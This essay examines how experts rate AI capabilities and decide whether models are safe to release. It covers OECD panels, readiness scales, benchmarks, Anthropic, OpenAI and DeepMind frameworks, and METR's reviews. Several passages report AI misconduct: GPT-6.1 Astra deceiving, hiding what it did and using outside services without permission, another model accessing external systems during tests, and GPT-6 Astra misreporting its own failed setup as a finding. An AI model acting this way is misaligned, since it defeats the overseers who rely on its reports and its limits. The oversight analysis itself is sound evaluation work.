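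In *A study of expert overconfidence*, Lin and Bier (2008) analyzed about 5,000 expert ranges, each meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing a value that later became known. Overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions, so widening every range by the same percentage would overcorrect some experts and leave others far too confident.

Asking experts about a technology's features and estimating its cost from past data may work better than asking them to forecast the cost. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues (2024) had experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much engineers must customize them for each site. They then matched the ratings to learning rates from similar technologies. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting cost ranges overlapped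 with actual costs by 83 to 100 percent. Wide ranges overlap more easily than narrow ones, and all three technologies already had long cost histories, so the method still needs a test on a technology whose costs nobody knows yet.

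## Expert ratings of what AI systems can do

People who judge what AI can do usually learn within a few years whether they were right, because the systems change so fast. By comparison, the forecasts that wind specialists made in 2015 for 2030 still can't be fully checked. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, has collected judgments of what AI can do since 2016.

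### Computer scientists rate AI on a test for adults

The OECD runs the Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy and numeracy with everyday questions, such as finding a fact in an article or counting goods in a photograph. In 2016 it asked 11 computer scientists which of the questions AI could answer. It repeated the exercise in 2021 with 11 experts, six of them from the first panel. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports the results.

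In an online survey, the 2021 panel rated their confidence that current AI could answer each of 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. They had to imagine a research team with one year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. They disagreed so much about numeracy that the organizers recruited four specialists in AI's mathematical reasoning, who rated those questions in September 2022. The table counts 75 and 100 percent as yes, counts 0 and 25 percent as no, and leaves out ratings of 50 percent. The majority sizes come from the OECD's summary of the results.

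| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions AI could answer, by majority vote | 80% | 66% |
| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| Questions on which two-thirds of experts agreed | 48 of 57 | 18 of 56 |
| "Maybe" or "don't know" answers | 20% | 12% |

A 62 percent majority is about what chance would produce. After the undecided answers drop out, some 13 experts are left per numeracy question. If 13 people toss coins, the larger side makes up on average

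$$\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac{\binom{12}{6}}{2^{12}}\approx 61\text{ percent}$$

of the group. For literacy, with about nine usable answers per question, coins would give 64 percent, well below the 78 percent that the experts reached.

The experts' disagreement on the numeracy test was largely between optimists and pessimists, and not the result of guessing. Five of the 15 gave ratings that averaged between 0 and 20 percent over the whole test, and four gave ratings that averaged between 80 and 100 percent. In Townes's pilot, by contrast, the raters had similar averages but disagreed about which technologies were mature. Subtracting each expert's leaning would help to rank the numeracy questions, but the leanings largely determine the estimated share of the test that AI can pass, which is what the OECD wanted to know. The 66 percent estimate therefore depends heavily on who was on the panel.

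The experts' confidence gave no warning of this. They answered "maybe" or "don't know" less often on numeracy, where they disagreed more.

### Why the experts split on numeracy

Optimists imagined a technique tuned to one question or a narrow set of similar ones, while pessimists imagined a single system that could handle every question in the test and others like it. The instructions called for one system per subject, but the numeracy questions mix tables, maps, graphs and photographs, and some experts judged each question on its own.

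One question shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks for the travel expenses on the last trip. Some experts rated AI high because they said a general question-answering system could learn to read such tables with enough training data. Others rated it low because, although they accepted that AI might solve this question, they doubted that anyone could build a system that solved all the questions.

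The 11 experts answered alone, saw their own ratings beside the group average, and then talked for four hours. They could change their answers afterward, but none did. Discussion could settle little because they were answering different questions.

The OECD rewrote the instructions for the four specialists, adding nine example questions and a fuller account of the skills involved, and asked each specialist to describe the system they were rating. All four found the task clear, but one gave mostly negative ratings, one gave mostly positive ratings and two fell in between. This time they differed in how they treated the year allowed for preparation. AI research on mathematics had moved so fast during 2022 that three of them thought a team starting then would succeed within the year. The fourth rated the techniques that already existed, but also expected AI to pass the test within a year. The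 four had nearly the same view of the field, yet the year's allowance led them to very different ratings, which would rarely happen with a missile sensor.

The ratings also did not follow the order of difficulty for people. By majority vote, the experts judged that AI could answer 75 percent of the questions at the second-easiest level but only 67 percent of the easiest ones. In 2016, the experts gave AI its lowest rating on a question many adults find trivial, which was to count packaged bottles in a photograph, because the packaging hid the bottles. Technology readiness levels assume that a technology that has passed a high level could also pass the lower ones, which is often false for AI.

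### What AI did next

These ratings are out of date, since both panels finished before ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The experts did agree that AI would be able to solve both tests completely by 2026.

OECD's *Putting AI to the test* reports that two GPT models, the family behind ChatGPT, outscored the average 15-year-old in reading and science on the international student test PISA, and that their mathematics was improving fast. By 2026, AI systems could solve mathematics problems far harder than anything in a test for adults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and 99.9 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. Neither benchmark includes a question with a photograph of bottles, but the forecast for 2026 looks right, and even the most pessimistic ratings of 2021 were out of date within a few years.

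Changes in an expert panel's scores can reflect changes in its membership or in its raters' standards, as well as progress in AI. Between 2016 and 2021 the literacy score rose 25 points, from 55 to 80 percent. Among the six experts who served on both panels, it rose 37 points, from 48 to 85 percent. The newcomers in 2021 included the two most pessimistic literacy raters and the two most optimistic. Vasile Rus, who served on both panels, lowered his ratings even though language models had improved enormously, explaining that he now had a more general system in mind.

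### Five levels for nine abilities

In June 2025 the OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, it developed them because the European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of AI capabilities and policymakers had no systematic measure they could understand. The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years.

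The experts chose nine human abilities: using language, dealing with people, solving problems, creating, thinking critically (including about one's own thinking), learning and remembering, seeing, handling objects, and acting intelligently through a robot. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists a tenth, consciousness. Each ability has a five-level scale, which Bortolaso describes as running from basic performance to human-equivalent and beyond. The OECD places the capabilities hardest for AI near the top, and each level has a short description of what systems at that level can do "accurately and consistently".

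Ordering the levels by difficulty for AI avoids the problem of the bottles, at least for the systems that the experts knew when they wrote the scales. The order could still break if a later system masters something near the top before something in the middle. Raters must also decide what "consistently" means. If a system succeeds nine times in ten, one rater may accept it and another may put it a level lower, much as engineers disagree about what makes an environment relevant. A short description of a level also covers many tasks, so raters still have to choose which ones to weigh, although they no longer have to imagine a development team with a budget.

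### Readiness scales for AI

Other researchers kept the nine readiness levels but changed what counts as evidence. *RAIL*, which reviews several of these scales, reports that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rewrote the levels for the European Commission's AI Watch project and plotted readiness against generality. A narrow system in a controlled setting may reach the top of the scale while a general version of the same technology remains basic research. A level therefore means little unless someone specifies how general the claimed capability is.

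The AI Watch chart would have helped the OECD's numeracy panel. The optimists were rating a narrow system and the pessimists a general one, so the chart could have shown both answers as two points on the same curve. Raters still have to agree on how general a system is, but the chart makes their disagreement visible.

Browne and colleagues interviewed American defense experts who considered the ordinary technology readiness scale ineffective for AI. In the scale they proposed, a system can't move up until it meets minimum requirements in five areas: alignment, justified confidence, governance, human readiness and data readiness. In their case studies, commercial products at level 9 on the ordinary scale could score as low as 1 on the new one. The scores differ because the scales use different criteria, not because raters disagree about the facts. A product may work daily for paying customers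 and still lack, for instance, the evidence to justify a commander's confidence in it. A buyer who sees only one of the two scores may badly misjudge the product.

Names add to the confusion, because Browne and colleagues called their scale the AI Readiness Level and *RAIL* uses the same name for a scale with different rules. Lavin and colleagues use levels 0 to 9 for machine learning and let a project drop to a lower level when its data or purpose changes. Müller and colleagues use 11 levels. "Level 4" could mean something different on each of these four scales.

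### One language model and ten theses

*RAIL* tests how much the wording of a scale matters when the rater stays the same. One language model, Qwen3 32B, rated the maturity of ten master's and doctoral theses from a Mexican research institute, mostly on robotics and computer vision. The model worked from a summary of each thesis and used three sets of definitions: the original levels, the AI Watch version, and the paper's own AI Readiness Level. *RAIL* also tests its own scale with a panel of eight prompts to the same model. One prompt judges the evidence, six look for gaps in areas such as data quality and legality, and a "chief expert" reviews the result.

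| Definitions | How the model rated | Average | Range | Theses at level 6 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original levels | One prompt | 4.7 | 4–6 | 2 |
| AI Watch version | One prompt | 6.2 | 4–7 | 7 |
| AI Readiness Level | One prompt | 4.7 | 3–5 | 0 |
| AI Readiness Level | Eight prompts | 4.5 | 3–5 | 0 |

A funder that requires level 6 would admit two theses, seven or none, depending on the definitions used. Treating the original and AI Watch wordings as two raters gives a consistency ICC of 0.52 and an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.25. One model's ratings under the two wordings agreed about as poorly as the ratings of Townes's human raters.

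The *RAIL* team thinks the AI Watch version inflated the ratings. For example, the model gave level 7, a prototype in its operational environment, to a 2009 thesis whose algorithm had reconstructed a single object with a real camera. The model's output included the caveat that testing on one object left the algorithm's generality uncertain. Student theses seldom produce technology that is one step from deployment, so the team is probably right that the ratings were too high. But nobody had established the true levels, so the experiment can't show which wording is most accurate.

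The eight-prompt panel isn't independent evidence either. All eight prompts go to the same model, which may have the same blind spots under each of them, and the chief may lower a level but never raise it. The panel did find a real weakness that the single prompt had missed, a sentence in a thesis on detecting tomatoes that admitted an imbalance in the test data. It could also find weaknesses that aren't there. If each of the six gap-finders raised a false alarm 5 percent of the time, independently, at least one would do so for

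$$1-0.95^6\approx 26\text{ percent}$$

of the theses, and a single alarm can cap the rating.

### The same readiness, seen from different professions

A June 2026 survey shows how much a readiness score depends on who gives it. Wang (2026), in *Whose readiness counts?*, recruited 982 people through an online platform to rate 17 AI and robotics challenges, such as robot chefs and quality control for batteries. They scored readiness from 1 to 5 by how well prepared and resourced the community seemed, so the ratings are weak evidence of technical maturity. The table gives the average difference from respondents without a technical background.

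| Background | People | Manufacturing | Biomedical | Hospitality | Cyber security | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 49 | +0.55 | +0.38 | +0.47 | +0.64 | +0.65 |
| AI and machine learning | 38 | +0.31 | +0.27 | +0.52 | +0.58 | +0.68 |
| Business | 163 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.39 | +0.45 |
| Engineering | 53 | +0.02 | −0.19 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.19 |

Manufacturing had the highest average readiness of the five areas (3.33) and hospitality the lowest (2.86). This 0.47 gap is smaller than the gap between computer scientists' and non-technical people's ratings of manufacturing alone. A panel of computer scientists would therefore make an industry look readier even if the industry had not changed.

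The computer scientists may have been right, since they probably know more about the available tools and research. Wang interprets the non-technical group's caution as a sign that it needs more training and support. Tichy's finding that people who claim more knowledge are more optimistic also fits this explanation. It fits the engineers less well, because they rated manufacturing no higher than people without technical training did. Wang's comparisons do not adjust for age or education, and the professional groups are small.

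Among the 864 survey respondents who rated every challenge, differences between the challenges accounted for 7.3 percent of the variation in ratings, and stable differences between people for 32.7 percent. The other 60 percent came from individual reactions to particular challenges and from noise. The absolute-agreement ICC for a single respondent is therefore about 0.07, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, a panel would need about 51 people to reach a reliability of 0.8. Wang's sample is far larger, so its averages are precise, but they would change if the mix of respondents did.

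### Judgment against measurement

Some expert predictions about AI can be checked by testing the systems. In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study on AI and biology, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do so before 2030, but testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in April 2025. Like the wind specialists, the experts underestimated how fast the technology would advance. Based on their own conditional estimate, they should have put the present risk about five times higher.

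Benchmarks can mislead too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing charts, and grades the results by hand against the standard it sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the rubric's items on average. Their index scores were also close, at 164 and 166, but the index hid differences in what each model does well. Lee notes in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167.

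The next month, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported hand-graded scores of 82 percent for Fable and 65 percent for Astra. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees.

Hong and colleagues explain why an index and a human grader can disagree. Benchmarks favor work a computer can score, while an employee also has to choose what matters and notice when something has gone wrong. They also warn against taking a score of 65 percent to mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to automation, because the model may be meeting mostly the easy items. A task passes only if the work meets every item. If a task had ten independent items, a model that meets 65 percent of them would pass about 1 percent of tasks, and one that meets 82 percent would pass about 14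 percent, so the 17-point gap would make a large practical difference. Neither model passed any task, which suggests that the remaining items are hard for both.

Hand grading is also a form of expert rating and has the same problems. Epoch wrote the tasks and set the standard, and the October round covered only five categories of work, so a few tasks could account for much of the gap. Another organization might penalize a cluttered chart less. Still, graders looking at finished work have to imagine much less than the OECD's experts did.

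The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index is the share of paid freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, on which human judges find an AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. These newer models also had better supporting software, so the rise can't be credited to the models alone.

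*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, and concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Where good tests are no longer available, assessments have to rely on expert judgment again.

### Which lessons from hardware carry over

The most useful lesson from hardware is to specify what the raters are rating, for which use and at what date. AI ratings also need to specify the exact model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts and budget. The OECD's two numeracy panels illustrate how raters can disagree when even one of these details is vague. Using outside raters and collecting first ratings privately also remain sensible, for the same reasons as in weapons programs.

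Ratings of AI systems become outdated much faster than ratings of hardware. A reviewer in 2007 could still learn something from a two-year-old rating of a drone's fan, but an AI rating of that age describes a system that most people have stopped using. Even if the model stays the same, its rating changes when someone writes a better prompt or connects a new tool.

Averaging the raters also works less well because tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, since a poor setup is more likely to hide an ability than to create one. In Epoch's October tasks, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token limit, the cap on how much text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

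Suppose $k$ teams test the same model, and each team's result falls short of the model's real ability by a random amount between 0 and $G$ points, with every amount equally likely. The average result is too low by $G/2$ however many teams take part, which makes the shortfall a shared bias. The best result is too low by only

$$\frac{G}{k+1}$$

on average. With $G=30$ and four teams, the average falls 15 points short and the best result 6. For the question of what a model can do, the best credible result is therefore the better guide, provided that the team can repeat it and the model hadn't seen the answers during training. For the question of how well a model will serve an ordinary user, the average is more informative, since ordinary users also write clumsy prompts.

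GAO has to accept that nobody will build 29 ships to show that a hull works 90 percent of the time, but a tester can run an AI model 29 times in an afternoon. Still, 29 successes on one task show only that the model is reliable at that task, not how well it will do on a different one.

Which rating serves an organization's interests is also less predictable for AI systems. A program office usually gains from a high rating. An AI company gains from a high rating when it sells a model's skills, but may gain from a low one when a high rating of those skills would commit it to stronger safeguards.

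## Judgments that an AI model is safe enough to release

Before an AI company releases a model, its staff judge whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, above which the company has promised stronger safeguards. They also judge its safety readiness, meaning how adequate the safeguards and the evidence for them are, given what the model can do. An optimistic rater underestimates the model's abilities or overestimates its safeguards.

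### Who decides at three companies

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4, July 8), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Its own experts draft the report, and their colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, afterward. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

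OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and that the company's leadership decides. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes and needs safeguards during development too. This version may soon be replaced. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began preparing a new one in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal tests, and that it also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

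Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, an internal governance body must approve a documented safety case before the company can deploy a model broadly. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, supports the lower, earlier capability levels but describes the governance section as thin.

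In a US weapons program, the manager supplies the evidence and an official elsewhere in the department accepts the rating. Each of the three AI companies rates the model it built, accepts the rating itself and earns the revenue from the model.

The safety threshold can also depend on competitors. Besides Anthropic's rule about other companies' risks, OpenAI's 2025 revision takes rivals' releases into account in setting its own threshold, Fortune (2025) reported. A sensible argument for this is that withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already on sale. But when the threshold moves with the market, the meaning of "safe enough" changes over time, even if the raters and the model stay the same.

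Anthropic has also changed its commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026 the company has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company to change or get around a threshold that its model crosses harmlessly, and to treat a clearly risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not.

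In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*. This approach avoids having to decide whether a particular model is just above or just below the "high" threshold, but some models may get safeguards they don't need.

Anthropic sometimes rates a model by comparing it with another. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged in July 2026 that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed. This method is quick and often reasonable, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

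### Sixteen colleagues and one question

A company can compare a clear test score with a threshold. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability stopped being useful for this because its models were passing most of them. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that showing a model had not reached its research threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job, had become harder and needed assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had given the same warning in the system card published with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore asked its staff for their judgment.

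Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports an early survey of seven researchers. None thought the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. Six estimated how much it raised their productivity, giving figures of 15, 20, 20, 30, 40 and about 100 percent. Even if the seven had been a random sample, their unanimity on the main question would have been weak evidence about the rest of the staff. If a share $s$ of all researchers disagreed, a random sample of seven would include none of them with probability $(1-s)^7$, which stays above 5 percent until $s$ reaches 35 percent.

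For Claude Opus 4.6, the survey became the main evidence. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven chose the lowest option, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", and five gave a different answer.

Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that one of the five had never directly answered the question and that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50 percent and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct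 this.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists further problems with the survey. The title and opening line told respondents that Anthropic would use the survey to rule the threshold in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge accurately how much AI affects their work, since its own controlled trials had shown that this is hard. It recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and either adding a "very unlikely" option below 1 percent or letting respondents choose their own percentage.

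The coarse scale is probably the most serious flaw. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 45 percent would give the same answers as sixteen who each put it at 1 percent, yet a company might reasonably release a model only in the second case.

Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, and not with the other 11, so it could find misreadings that overstated the model's abilities but not ones that understated them. The Army's reviewers had the same limitation when they checked only technologies that the program claimed were mature. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

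METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 with no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Of five main claims in Anthropic's report, METR agreed with four and was uncertain about one, but it found significant problems in the reasoning behind three. A statistic that compared only the final verdicts would have shown perfect agreement.

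If METR is right about Opus 4.6, the five initial answers were false alarms, a rate of 31 percent. People who misread a question will raise the alarm even about a harmless model, and a company that gets many false alarms will learn to explain alarms away. Testing the wording on a few colleagues beforehand would have taken little time.

### How many dissents should stop a release

Suppose that five people each judge a model independently. If the model has crossed a threshold, each notices with probability 0.4. If it has not, each raises a false alarm with probability 0.1. The chance that at least $m$ of them object is

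$$\sum_{j=m}^{5}\binom{5}{j}\,p^{\,j}(1-p)^{5-j},$$

with $p=0.4$ for a model that has crossed and $p=0.1$ for one that has not. A majority rule ($m=3$) catches 32 percent of crossings and gives false alarms for 0.9 percent of harmless models. Acting on any single objection ($m=1$) catches 92 percent, with false alarms for 41 percent.

Colleagues' judgments are seldom independent, and the effect depends on what the colleagues share. They may talk and adopt one person's view, or they may read the same incomplete test results and so be unable to detect some threshold crossings, however carefully they look.

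In the table's "shared view" columns, all five people adopt one person's judgment half the time and judge independently otherwise. In the "shared evidence" columns, half of all crossings leave no trace in the test results, and each person notices each remaining crossing with probability 0.8, so the average chance of noticing a crossing is still 0.4.

| Objections needed | Independent: caught | Independent: false alarms | Shared view: caught | Shared view: false alarms | Shared evidence: caught | Shared evidence: false alarms |
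|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 41% | 66% | 25% | 50% | 41% |
| Two | 66% | 8% | 53% | 9% | 50% | 8% |
| Three | 32% | 0.9% | 36% | 5% | 47% | 0.9% |

When raters share views, the rules produce more similar results, and acting on a single objection catches far fewer crossings. If all five raters always agree, they are equivalent to one rater, and every rule catches 40 percent of crossings with a 10 percent false alarm rate. When they share incomplete evidence, the company can act on a single objection and still catch only half of the crossings.

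Which rule is best depends on the costs. Let $q$ be the share of models that have crossed a threshold and $M$ the harm of missing one, measured in needless delays. Acting on a single objection beats a majority vote when

$$M>\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{F_1-F_3}{C_1-C_3},$$

where $F$ and $C$ are the false-alarm and catch rates for one and three objections. If one model in ten has crossed, the independent raters need $M$ to be above about 6. This is a low bar if the harm in question is a catastrophe. With shared evidence the figure is about 125, because the extra alarms catch almost nothing that a majority would have missed.

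An extra rater with separate evidence helps much more. Suppose the five still share their evidence and vote by majority, but the company also stops if one outside tester objects. The tester has the same error rates as an insider but makes mistakes independently of the five. The combined rule catches 68 percent of crossings and raises false alarms for 11 percent of harmless models.

The example assumes that one in ten people raises a false alarm. If the rate were 31 percent, as the Opus 4.6 survey suggests, 85 percent of harmless models would draw an objection from at least one of five independent colleagues, and a company that stopped for every objection would release almost nothing. It is therefore reasonable to follow up with dissenters instead of stopping, but the company should question the others as well, and the person asking should have no stake in the release.

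### Two decisions against release

A company's assessment of its own model sometimes leads it to withhold the model. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked of it without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

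*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers raised concerns about the model during internal testing. The model hid what it had or had not done during a task, and it used outside services without permission. OpenAI cancelled it the day before its developer conference, where it could have announced the model. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

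This shows that a developer's own raters can stop a launch. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers dislike an assistant that lies and acts without permission. A harder test would be a model that customers like and buy but that gives too much help to someone building a weapon. OpenAI has not published how many of its raters objected or how far the model fell short of the release standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was close.

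On November 30, Anthropic went further and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy no longer committed the company to such a pause but allowed one.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a share sale on November 19, before it announced the pause. The company had, however, given one warning before trading began. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy. Investors who understood what that meant could take it into account.

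Two public refusals do not give a refusal rate, because a company can also delay a model quietly or retrain it until it passes.

### Reviewers who depend on the developer

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest equivalent in AI to the independent checks on the Army's technologies. The review arrangements vary a good deal. The table compares four reviews from 2026.

| Month | What METR assessed | Evidence it had | Anthropic's control over the text |
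|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated-research section of the February Risk Report | Internal documents, survey questions, answers to its queries | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
| September | Claude Mythos 5.1, before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview, ten working days of access | Could review and edit the summary |
| October | Misalignment section of the August Risk Report | The internal report alone | Could redact or veto; redacted nothing |
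| November | Automated-research section of the August Risk Report | The private report and extensive non-public data | Could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

METR (2026) worked without pay on its September assessment, relying mainly on information from Anthropic and running a small number of its own tests. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their October review "relatively lightweight" and say that Anthropic's comments changed none of their conclusions.

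Reviewers who read only what the developer wrote share its blind spots, even when nobody edits their reviews. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens conversations for dangerous requests. It had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who had rated those safeguards from the earlier documents would have made the same mistake, but a simple check of whether the software was running would have found the gap.

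The August report also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic expressed less confidence in it because its best tests no longer registered improvements.

This rating led to the clearest disagreement so far. A model crosses Anthropic's current research threshold if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress doubles, for reasons that plausibly include automation, compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. Doubling the pace means doubling the exponent, so if effective computing normally grows ninefold a year,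 it would grow by a factor of $9^2$, or 81, at twice the pace.

According to Webull, Anthropic concluded in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

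Alongside that review, METR published an estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). With less certainty, METR attributed most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. Two raters who accept all of this could still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, because the central estimate is at the threshold.

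The choice of baseline could change the conclusion. If the fastest earlier stretch of progress was 25 percent quicker than the period METR used, METR's estimate of 2 falls to 1.6 when measured against that stretch. Engineers face the same kind of problem when they disagree about whether a test environment was relevant enough for level 6.

Outsiders can't check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions, and it described what was missing. It noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second reviewer might read it differently, but none has published a rating of it.

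A further difficulty, with no equivalent in defense, is that an AI model can help assess its own safety. The August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section with Claude's own review of the risk assessment. Anthropic's policy recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the analysis, because a deceptive model could manipulate the results.

### Scorecards for whole companies

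Other outsiders grade developers instead of models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, publishes an AI Safety Index based on many indicators. One of these, *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), records whether each of seven companies had run a controlled trial of how much its models help people plan an attack. As of July 2025, only Anthropic had done so.

In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and another group also used Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

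Graders will easily agree on whether a company ran such a trial, but they will probably disagree more about how much credit it deserves. Groups of nine give a trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large, so a trial this size could easily miss a modest but dangerous improvement. A company that ran no trial learned even less, but a generous grade for Anthropic's trial could reward the effort of running it more than the evidence it produced.

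METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies by the components they share, such as capability thresholds. Like a technology readiness calculator, this method gives repeatable answers. It also has the calculator's weakness, because a policy can contain every component and still leave the important judgments to the people who want to release the model. The commentary on Google DeepMind's framework similarly criticizes the company for still relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

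### Why developers judge their own models

Developers have some good reasons to keep the decision in-house. Their staff use the models every day, while outside testers have only brief access. Evaluators can also run out of hard tests. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks, it could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged the model unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

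Anthropic also points out that no well-established organizations or procedures exist for reviewing Risk Reports, and it calls its external reviews an experiment. It requires an external review only when a model crosses the research threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, or when the Trust requests one. It bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company and asks for reviewers whose income doesn't depend entirely on AI developers.

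Secrecy is a further, but weak, reason for keeping the rating in-house. Anthropic said that it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers" from METR's October assessment. This justifies hiding details from the public, but METR had already read the material in confidence. Companies have also started to accept outside assessors. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies.

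The last reason is competition. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This argument concerns how to act on a rating and doesn't explain why the developer should be the one to make it. Anthropic thinks third parties with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best judges of whether a safety argument is adequate.

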